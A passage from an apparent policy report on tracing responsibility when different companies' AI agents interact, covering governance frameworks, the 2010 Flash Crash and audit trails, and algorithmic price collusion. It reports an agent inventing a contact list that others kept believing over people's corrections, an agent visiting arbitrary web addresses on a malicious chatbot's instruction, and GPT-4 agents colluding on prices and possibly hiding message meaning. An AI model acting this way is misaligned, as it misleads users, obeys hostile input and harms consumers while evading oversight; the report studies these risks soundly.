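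A company that runs the whole system can also correct what its agents share. The 2026 report describes the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share files and a group chat. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing who made the file, and from what, would have helped expose the mistake. The operator eventually banned o3, which it could do only because it ran the platform.

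Even with this much control, a company may not be able to tell which agent was at fault. Reid and colleagues give three reasons: the records may be incomplete, they may be complete but leave it unclear which step was decisive, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many reasonable actions. They say better record-keeping would solve the first two problems, but that seems too optimistic for the second, where the records are already complete.

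For cases where no single step is decisive, they suggest deciding in advance which role is accountable, such as the system's owner. Somebody then has to answer for the outcome even if nobody can find its cause. One company can do this with an internal rule, but four companies would have to agree on it.

### What changes between companies

The 2026 report analyses each failure as a chain of causes. A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely, and a failure mode is the way the agents then go wrong and cause harm. Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls limit the harm afterwards. Assurance activities check that both work. The other controls depend on foundational controls, such as identities and logs.

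In the recruitment example, the risk factor is that C and D use the same words with different meanings. The failure is that C's agent reads "not confirmed" as "no", and the consequence is the rejection. Reid and colleagues give a similar example, in which a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order form that contains "coffee", "18" and "03-07-2026". The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier plans to deliver 18 crates on 3 July. Like IMDA, Reid and colleagues recommend structured messages, such as this form, instead of free text, but these messages only work if the companies agree on what each field means.

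Reid and colleagues identify who could apply each control. When companies share a marketplace or have some other common rules, an individual company can apply a control itself, the participants can apply it through the agreement that binds them all, or the operator of their shared technical infrastructure can apply it. C can test its own agent against an imitation of D's. Defining "not confirmed" for everyone or making joint tests compulsory requires an agreement. The infrastructure operator can reject messages in the wrong format and look for patterns across all the agents.

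| Task | One company runs every agent | Several companies under common rules | No common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace an outcome | Log every agent's actions | Connect each company's signed records through shared identities and a shared log | Identify one's own agents and hope that others do the same |
| Keep agents within their authority | Change any agent's permissions | Confirm terms before a deal and allow time to cancel | Limit one's own agents' tools and spending |
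| Oversee the system | Watch and stop any agent | Have the platform monitor all agents and pause them if necessary | Watch and stop one's own agents |
| Test the system | Test all the agents together | Hold joint tests, if the agreement requires them | Test one's own agent against simulated hostile ones |

A company loses some controls when its agent interacts with another company's agent. It can't read the other company's logs, see how the other agent works or switch that agent off, and it can't take back data or undo a purchase unless the other side cooperates. This can happen without the company noticing, for example when it builds a customer service agent for people and a customer sends an AI assistant instead.

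Companies may also not want to use the controls they do have. If sellers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high, the sellers profit. Reid and colleagues therefore think a marketplace has to require monitoring. In their example, sellers must report any sign of collusion in their agents' reasoning and withdraw those agents, and so give up a profit. The marketplace's own monitoring of price movements, which they propose as a fallback, looks more dependable.

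### A purchase above the limit

In one scenario in the 2026 report, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace, where each supplier has its own sales agent. Server maintenance stretches the negotiation over a few days. Meanwhile, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permissions system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it agrees to a price above $10,000.

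The supplier has accepted an offer that looked valid and may already have shipped the hardware or set stock aside, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. If both agents had belonged to one company, someone could simply have cancelled the order.

The buyer could have prevented this alone by having its agent recheck the limit before committing, or by having a person approve the final deal. The marketplace could have required both agents to confirm the terms and then allowed a cancellation period. The supplier could have done little because it couldn't see the buyer's limit.

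Confirming the terms might not have caught the mistake unless a person at the buyer read the confirmation. The two agents agreed on the price, and a buyer won't want to reveal its limit to a supplier while they are bargaining. Elsewhere in the report, Reid and colleagues describe a technique that might help, in which an agent proves a claim, such as that it has enough funds, without revealing the details. At the time of sale, the supplier's agent could ask for proof that the price was within the buyer's current limit.

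To settle the dispute fairly, the marketplace would need to know when the buyer lowered the limit, when its agent last checked it, and when the deal closed. The marketplace may know when the deal closed, but only the buyer has records of the limit. A buyer that regretted a valid deal could falsely claim that it had lowered the limit in time. When companies' records have to be combined, Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign its own records and that all share a log in which any alteration would show. They acknowledge that a signature doesn't prove an event happened. It only commits the company to its version of events, so it is most useful if the company signs before a dispute arises.

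Responsibility for the purchase is fairly easy to establish with good records, because the buyer set the wrong limit and its agent failed to recheck it. The rejected applicant's case would still be difficult even if all four companies signed and shared their records, because every agent acted within its authority.

### Agents that meet without common rules

If B's agent found C's service on the open internet, there would be no marketplace to set terms or settle disputes. Reid and colleagues think a company operating there can either restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile counterpart can't do much harm, or let a more capable agent rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation.

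Such standards exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt made encrypted connections nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically. They think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken this on.

Agents' identities would also have to be traceable to people. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 90 agents each. If one person can register 90 agents, those agents can recommend one another, so a long list of recommendations means very little.

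### What can be checked, and who uses it

An auditor could check much of what IMDA recommends, such as whether every agent has its own identity, whether staff can delete logs, and how often reviewers overrule an agent. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't assign anyone to check whether companies follow it.

The Australian controls for several companies are just as concrete, since one can check whether a marketplace has defined its terms, run joint tests and connected its participants' logs. However, Reid and colleagues prescribe none of these controls, because the right choice depends on how much harm is possible. They also make no policy recommendations, and the Australian government has not committed to any action. The controls would become binding only if a marketplace wrote them into its terms, and it could then exclude companies that refused to comply. An operator that earns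 a commission on every sale may be reluctant to introduce cancellation periods or suspend sellers.

Contracts also mainly protect the companies that sign them, and the rejected applicant has signed nothing with C or D. Singapore's framework offers her a little more, because IMDA advises companies to give people who deal with their agents a human contact for complaints about decisions. If B did this, she could complain to B, and B could ask C for an explanation.

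Some evidence suggests that companies use the practices in Singapore's framework. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the case studies as showing how organisations have applied it, including to multi-agent systems and third-party agents. But the case studies don't establish that the framework changed what these organisations did. GovTech, the government's technology agency, began rolling out coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework existed. The companies also describe their own systems and give few figures on whether failures became less frequent.

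Nearly all the case studies concern agents under one organisation's control. The drug company MSD deals with other companies' agents, but by default it confines each vendor's agents to that vendor's own software. This is probably wise for now, though it avoids interaction risks rather than managing them. Google and several Singapore agencies came closest to a test across organisations when they had an agent run safety tests on third-party chatbots. They checked how the agent would respond to a malicious chatbot and found that it sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses when told to.

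The Australian report is only four months old and doesn't describe any group of companies that uses all of its controls, but some of the controls exist. Since January 2026, some customers of two Australian banks have been able to let an AI agent pay for purchases through Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made the payment. Banks and merchants have a reason to want this, because one of them may have to bear the cost if the customer disputes the payment. By contrast, when a credential checker fails to confirm a genuine degree, the applicant is the one harmed.

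## Financial trading and rules that trace orders across firms

Rival companies' automated systems have interacted on stock exchanges for decades, and the law there already requires much of what Singapore and Australia only recommend. An order to sell shares can pass from an investor's software to a broker's and then to an exchange's in a fraction of a second, and US regulators can later look up who handled it at each step. They built much of this tracing system after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010.

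### The Flash Crash

Two US federal agencies supervise these markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and share options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. The crash began in a future called the E-mini, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades on a single exchange, run by CME Group.

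Investors were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2.32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth over $4 billion, to protect its portfolio against further falls. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This kept its share of trading small, but much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds or less. When these firms traded more with one another, the investor's program sold faster, even though there were no more buyers willing to hold the contracts than before. It sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes.

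The high-frequency traders at first bought many of these contracts and then tried to sell them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the regulators' figures. Between 2.41 and 2.44 the price of the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. Then, in about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth, nearly half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Meanwhile, programs that profit from price differences between markets bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges.

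At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. But many shares kept falling, because firms that normally stand ready to buy had switched off their systems. A few shares sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. By 3 p.m. most prices had nearly recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

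This risk came almost entirely from interaction, since selling a fixed share of volume, reselling quickly and trading on price gaps are all ordinary trading strategies.

### A long reconstruction and a longer dispute

The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) only 12 days after the crash. By then, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), staff had analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares, and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities at every exchange in every millisecond of the day. The final report came out on 30 September, just under five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

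E-mini trades were easier to trace because one exchange held records of every trade and the accounts behind it. For shares, the SEC had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this work as cumbersome and error-prone. Records from different sources often had no common field to link them, and the logs of the four recruitment companies have the same problem.

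The final report treated the 75,000-contract sale as the trigger. On the day the report came out, CME Group (2010) objected that the sale was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale. Chilton (2010), one of the CFTC's own commissioners, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The sale could still have been the trigger, since a relatively small sale can be enough in a market with few buyers, but CME's figures make it harder to blame the seller alone.

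Using the E-mini records, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that the most active of these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This makes it harder to hold them responsible, because their usual trading was harmful only in combination with what others were doing.

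In April 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. Sarao had used a program to place large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal. On 6 May 2010 his program changed or replaced such orders more than 19,000 times. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

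His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that he had caused the crash. He had switched the program off about five minutes before prices reached their lowest point. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) analysed the order data and thought his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the original explanation, a badly executed large sale in a nervous market.

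Spoofing is easy to miss partly because it leaves little trace in records of completed trades. The SEC says this of its own older reporting system, which contains no cancelled orders. The Sarao case is therefore partly an argument for fuller records. But better records did not end the dispute, which is now about whether the crash would have occurred without the large sale, or without Sarao. Answering that requires knowing how thousands of other programs would have reacted, and no log of actual orders contains that information. Formal measures of causal responsibility, which try to divide an outcome among those who contributed to it, depend on the same missing information.

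### One order through the US records

The SEC proposed a shared record of share and option orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail, less than three weeks after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash that prompted it.

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker's program sends half of them straight to an exchange and the other half to a second broker, which sends them to another exchange. The table shows the route of the half sent through the second broker.

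| Step | Who reports it | What links it to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| The fund places its order | First broker | The broker's own order number, with a code for the fund |
| The first broker passes on 5,000 shares | Both brokers | An identifier that travels with the order and appears in both reports |
| The second broker sends them to an exchange | Second broker and exchange | Another identifier that appears in both reports |
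| A buyer's order matches | Exchange | The numbers of the selling and buying orders |

Each firm also reports any change or cancellation, normally by the next morning. A central database then matches the reports in pairs, an approach the SEC calls a "daisy chain", and gives the whole chain a single reference number. A regulator can therefore trace a suspicious sale back to the fund, or find all the fund's orders.

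Under this method, each firm only has to pass an identifier to the next and report it. The firms don't have to agree on one reference number in advance or show one another their records. If the recruitment companies did the same, company A might still not know about D, but someone with access to all the reports could trace the rejection from the applicant's file to D's failed lookup in minutes.

Putting the reports in the right order depends on how closely firms' clocks agree. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, recheck them during the day and retain logs of this for three years. That is precise enough for a pension fund's order, but a high-frequency trader can send many orders in 50 milliseconds. When two firms' programs react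 to each other at that speed, the records may not show which acted first.

The audit trail also doesn't cover futures, so it would not have included the sale of 75,000 E-minis or any of Sarao's E-mini orders. If a similar crash happened now, the SEC could trace the fall through the stock exchanges much faster than in 2010, but it would still have to combine its data with the CFTC's to find out how the fall reached those exchanges.

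### Checks on orders before they reach the market

Records help only after orders have been sent, but the market access rule, which the SEC also adopted in November 2010, makes brokers screen orders before they reach an exchange. Some brokers had let customers' programs send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. A broker must now block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes, and it must generally control these checks itself, not leave them to the customer. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

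Under the rule, every order has at least one company responsible for it, no matter who wrote the program that created it. The rule can also simplify liability, as the Knight Capital case shows. In August 2012 the trading firm installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the change reactivated old code on the eighth. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

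Knight's trades moved the prices of many shares, and other firms' programs reacted to those movements. The SEC had to establish only that Knight's controls were inadequate, not who had caused what, and in 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty. A duty to carry out a particular check is much easier to enforce than a duty not to cause harm, though it helps only if the regulator has thought of the right check. For example, a rule requiring a person to review every rejection based on an unconfirmed degree would have covered company C.

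Circuit breakers work across the whole market, pausing trading when prices move too far, as CME's five-second pause did in 2010. US exchanges extended such pauses to individual shares after that year's crash. Since 2013, they have also halted all share trading temporarily when the S&P 500 falls by 7 or 13 per cent in a day, and for the rest of the day when it falls by 20 per cent. The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020.

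The great advantage of a circuit breaker is that it can be used before anyone knows which program is at fault. But it can also create new interactions. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders found it hard to value a fund when they couldn't trade the shares in it. A circuit breaker also needs a sign of trouble that a machine can measure, such as a falling price. A wrongful rejection doesn't produce such a sign, and neither do pricing programs that keep prices steadily too high, which fall under competition law.

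### How the EU identifies algorithms

The EU's rules are in the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm decides details such as whether to place an order, when, and at what price, with limited or no human intervention. Many AI trading agents would fit this definition. Unlike the AI Act, MiFID II therefore has a legal category for software that acts by itself, whatever technology the software uses.

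If the pension fund sold its shares on a European exchange, the broker would report the sale to its national authority by the end of the next working day. The report has to identify the client. If the broker made the investment decision, one field contains a code for the person or algorithm within the firm that made it. Another contains a code for the person or algorithm that determined how to execute the sale. The broker must give each algorithm its own code, use it consistently and never reuse it for another.

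Several people and programs often contribute to a trade, and the firm must then record which one had primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that a company should decide in advance which role is accountable. Because the entry reflects the firm's own criteria, it does not establish what caused the trade.

The US audit trail doesn't identify the algorithm behind an order, because the SEC's list of required information doesn't include it. The EU has no single database that links an order's whole path. Instead, exchanges and firms keep order records for five years, and authorities request them as needed. Roughly speaking, US regulators can more easily find out which firms handled an order, while European regulators can more easily find out which program within a firm was behind it.

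European rules on clock accuracy are also stricter than the SEC's. The standards that took effect in 2018 allowed high-frequency traders' clocks to deviate by at most 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), while the SEC's limit of 50 milliseconds is 500 times as large.

MiFID II requires more preparation for deploying algorithms than the US rules do. A firm must test an algorithm before deploying it or changing it substantially, in an environment separate from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must approve the deployment. The algorithm then starts under limits, for example on the number of shares it may trade and the size of its orders. Exchanges must offer simulations of their markets, including disorderly conditions, and must require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid causing disorder. These simulations resemble the shared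 test environments that Nugteren proposes under the AI Act. However, they do not contain rivals' actual programs, because firms keep these secret.

Each firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. To use it, the firm has to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Traceability therefore helps the firm during an emergency as well as investigators afterwards. A kill function can't reverse a completed trade, though, and many AI agents take actions that also can't be reversed once, for example, somebody has read an email or a job has gone to another applicant.

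### What the audit trail costs

The US audit trail has become far more expensive than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges originally budgeted over $248 million for 2025, and their 2026 budget, after cuts, was about $156 million. Building the system had cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. Costs have exceeded the plan mainly because of data volume. The 2016 plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

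These sums are small relative to the trading they cover. Brokers pay a fee of $0.000001 per share for the last eight months of 2026, according to the Federal Register notice *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). The pension fund's broker would owe one cent for selling 10,000 shares, though it must also pay to produce its own reports.

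In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In March 2026 the SEC replaced it with a model that splits the cost evenly between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged the new model within days, and it expires in March 2028. Brokers also complain that they have no vote on how the system works. Four groups of exchanges controlled 21 of the 27 votes, by one exchange regulator's count.

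Critics also object that the database lets the government watch what ordinary investors do. Plaintiffs in a Texas class action dispute that the SEC had the authority to order the system. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). When case files leaked from the SEC in 2026, the association cited the leak as proof of the danger (Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

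The critics have largely won on this point. The SEC first allowed the exchanges to stop collecting social security numbers, then names and addresses, and in January 2026 it let them delete the customer details they already had. A code still links all of a customer's orders, even those placed through different brokers, but a regulator must ask a broker to find out who the customer is. This seems a good compromise that could also suit records of AI agents. Investigators can follow the chain without knowing anyone's name, and they need a specific reason to ask for one.

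Some of the cuts may weaken investigations. Since March 2026 the exchanges have been allowed to delete data more than three years old, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the crash, so in a similar case involving shares, the exchanges might already have deleted the records of the cancelled orders.

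On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Firms would report much the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or a body it chooses, and Congress would pay. Randall reports that the SEC hopes to save more than $100 million a year. Several large firms and exchanges, including Citadel and Nasdaq, had already supported public funding. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the present system will continue for some time.

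### Conditions that AI agents do not meet

Tracing trades depends on arrangements that predate the record-keeping rules. AI agents that interact on the open internet have hardly any of these arrangements.

| Condition | Share trading | AI agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed members | Only registered brokers can send orders to an exchange, and they can lose that right | Anyone can run an agent, often without giving a name |
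| Central venues | Exchanges record every order they receive | Agents can contact one another directly |
| Standard messages | An order has set fields, and firms can only place, pass on, change, cancel or execute it | Agents can write anything, and each may understand it differently |
| A supervisor with access | The SEC can read the linked records of all firms | No authority can demand records from every company involved |

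OpenAI's agents on the German wiki illustrate most of these gaps, because they needed no licence to post there and nothing tied their edits to a company.

Licensing matters most, because the other conditions are hard to enforce without it. A broker that fails to report its orders risks fines and eventually the loss of its business. Even with licensing, the industry did not build shared records voluntarily. A 1996 settlement with the SEC required the body that ran Nasdaq to create an audit trail for Nasdaq shares, and another settlement in 2000 required the options exchanges to create their own. This is a reason to doubt that voluntary guidance will get companies with interacting agents to link their logs.

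Most agents don't pose enough risk to justify licensing every company that runs one. A marketplace with common rules, of the kind Reid and colleagues describe, can create similar conditions on a smaller scale. If the four recruitment companies had used one, the operator could have identified all of them on the day the applicant complained. Judging by the Flash Crash, the companies might still have argued for years about whether D's answer or C's rule was the cause.

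Standard messages could have prevented the misunderstanding, but they are harder to write for recruitment than for share trading, because employers disagree about what makes an applicant qualified, while traders all mean the same thing by a price and a quantity. A marketplace could still make simple changes, such as replacing "not confirmed" with a choice between "false" and "could not tell".

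## Pricing algorithms and competition law

Since 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change within minutes to the national competition authority, which passes the data on to price comparison services. Anyone with the data can see which station raised its price first and how quickly its neighbour followed. But if the two stations' software has learned to keep prices high, even a complete record may contain no evidence of illegal conduct.

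Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing software keeps prices above the level competition would produce. In this sense, "collusion" doesn't imply that anyone broke the law.

### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each choose a high or a low price every morning. The table shows station 1's profit for the day. Station 2's profits are the same with the roles swapped.

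| | Station 2 charges the high price | Station 2 charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Station 1 charges the high price | €1,000 | €200 |
| Station 1 charges the low price | €1,400 | €600 |

If the two stations competed for a single day, both would choose the low price, because it earns more whatever the other station does. Each would make €600, although each would make €1,000 if both chose the high price. But they compete every day, so each can react to what the other did the day before.

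Many experiments use a simple learning method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit a price will bring in the long run, given the prices both stations charged the day before. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. It then updates its estimate for the price it charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow)

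Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much it values future profit. Both are between 0 and 1.

At first, undercutting earns each program more, so both often charge the low price. Each also learns to answer a low price with a low price, because keeping its own price high would earn it only €200. Occasionally both try the high price on the same day, which raises their estimates of what that price earns. A program that then undercuts earns €1,400 once, but the other responds with a low price. If both stay low for three days before returning to the high price, the undercutter makes €3,200 over the four days instead of the €4,000 it would have made by keeping its price high. Once its estimates reflect this, it stops undercutting. The programs have learned to punish price cuts without exchanging messages or being programmed to do so.

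Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) found this behaviour in simulations with 15 possible prices. They measured collusion as (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit), which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers price like a single monopolist. Their programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, rather than failed to learn that undercutting was profitable.

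However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. If they set one price a day, 400,000 rounds would take more than a thousand years. The result also depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found much lower prices when programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, by working out what those prices would have earned.

### The German petrol stations

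The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law in the UK. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) lists many theoretical papers and simulations that support concern about algorithmic collusion, but only two studies of real markets that do. In one, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software that learns became widely available there in 2017.

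The researchers had detailed price data but no list of the stations that had bought the software. They therefore looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, by different amounts, or faster in response to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these changes occurred at about the same time.

Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy software when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore used the behaviour of each station's brand. A station is more likely to adopt the software if its head office is introducing it nationwide, and that decision has little to do with the station's local competitors.

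Stations without a local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the pricing software, so it apparently didn't raise profits just by pricing better. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it. If both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 version of the study. The rise began about a year after the second station adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. In the published version, the pattern was similar in markets with three stations, where margins rose only once all three had adopted it.

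This study is the best evidence that algorithmic collusion happens outside simulations, but the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and could not see how it worked. Two neighbouring stations may have bought it from the same supplier. The study therefore can't establish whether their programs learned independently or a shared supplier coordinated them, and the law treats these two cases very differently. A competition authority could find out by demanding the stations' contracts and software logs.

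Musolff's study of online sellers suggests that pricing programs don't need to learn in order to push prices up. Some sellers used simple rules that regularly raised their prices to tempt competitors to follow.

### Experiments with language models

A company can use a language model to set prices without first training it in its own market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this removes one of the main practical barriers to algorithmic collusion. Another barrier is that competitors may be able to exploit a Q-learning program.

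In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents built on GPT-4 compete in a simulated market for 300 rounds. In each round an agent saw past prices and sales, read notes it had written to itself, and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents still settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, though neither wording would look suspicious to a manager or a regulator.

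The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. An investigator could read these notes, whereas a Q-learning program leaves only a table of numbers. But a model's written reasons aren't always its real ones, so the notes are weaker evidence than a human manager's email would be.

Agents can also limit competition by dividing a market among themselves. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), they did this in a simulated market with several products.

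Both experiments used few sellers in a stable market. Real companies face changing costs and new competitors, and a manager may overrule the software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* by Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan (2026) is probably the most important follow-up. According to the CMA, it found that using more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk of collusion. This weakens the case for generalising from two copies of the same model, but it is less reassuring if most companies in an industry build their pricing agents on the same few models.

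GPT-4 is also several generations old. A more capable model might reach profitable collusion sooner, or its training might make it more likely to follow competition law. The experiments show that language models can collude without being told to, but not how often they would in a real market.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

US law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU and UK law prohibit anti-competitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, even without a formal agreement. A concerted practice requires some contact between the companies, direct or indirect. A petrol station does not break these rules by watching the price across the road and matching it. The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high by anticipating one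 another's reactions, is not in itself unlawful.

One reason for this limit is that reacting to competitors is a normal part of competition. A station that matches a price cut gives its customers a better deal that day, but if its competitors expect it to match every cut, they have little reason to lower their prices.

A second reason is that it is hard to say what a guilty company should have done instead. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court can't sensibly order companies to ignore their competitors' likely reactions when they set prices. A court can order them to stop meeting or exchanging price lists. Evidence of contact also helps a court tell whether two petrol stations raised prices because they colluded or because crude oil became more expensive.

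Suppose investigators have complete records from the two stations, showing which program set each price, which company ran it, who switched it on, and how it would have responded to a price cut. They would avoid one difficulty in the rejected job applicant's case, where no company had the whole record. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) says that businesses remain responsible for pricing decisions shaped by AI, so neither station can blame its software. But if each program learned independently, the stations were probably free to charge those prices, and tracing the harm to them doesn't make their conduct illegal.

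### What the law reaches

Whether high prices are illegal therefore depends on how they came about.

| How prices became high | What investigators need to prove | How far the law reaches |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on prices and used software to carry out the agreement | The agreement | Clearly illegal |
| Competitors used the same pricing supplier | That they coordinated through the supplier, for example by pooling confidential data | Often illegal, and the subject of most new law |
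| Each company's program learned independently | No agreement exists to prove | Usually legal, though some authorities can intervene without a breach |

The first situation arose in a 2016 CMA case. Two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. GB eye reported the arrangement and avoided a fine, while Trod was fined £163,371. The CMA did not need to establish what the software had learned, because people had made the agreement.

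Competitors that share a supplier may coordinate without contacting one another. In a Lithuanian case that the EU's Court of Justice ruled on in 2016, the operator of an online booking system sent travel agencies a message about limiting discounts, then capped them in the software. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they had distanced themselves from it. But sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it, so liability could depend on a log of who had opened it.

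The best-known American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that it used confidential data supplied by landlords to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle with the department without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' non-public data when recommending a rent, and allows such data in training only if it is at least a year old. These restrictions remove one way to coordinate, but they would not affect the German petrol stations, whose prices are all public.

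Competitors don't break the law merely by using the same pricing software. In August 2025 a US federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software, but the case did not involve pooling the hotels' confidential data. In the UK, the CMA opened an investigation in March 2026 into whether hotel chains had shared sensitive information through a data analytics provider, according to Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion*. The CMA also warns that suppliers can break the law themselves if they use confidential information from competing businesses to make recommendations to those businesses.

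California went further with a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two stations that gave the same language model each other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but they would break the law only if there was a conspiracy or coercion.

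The law hardly covers pricing algorithms that learn independently. However, the CMA can open a market investigation into why competition in a whole market works badly, and then order changes without showing that the companies reached any understanding. Germany's competition authority has had a similar power since 2023. Neither power lets the authority punish companies for past prices. That seems fair if the companies broke no rule, but customers who overpaid get nothing back.

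The case is harder if two companies' agents discuss prices in messages without any person knowing. EU law can hold a company responsible for price-fixing by an employee even if its managers knew nothing, and a court might treat an agent the same way. The messages would then be the evidence of an agreement, so proving it would depend heavily on whether the companies had kept them and whether the agents had hidden their meaning.

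### The UK regulators' statement of October 2026

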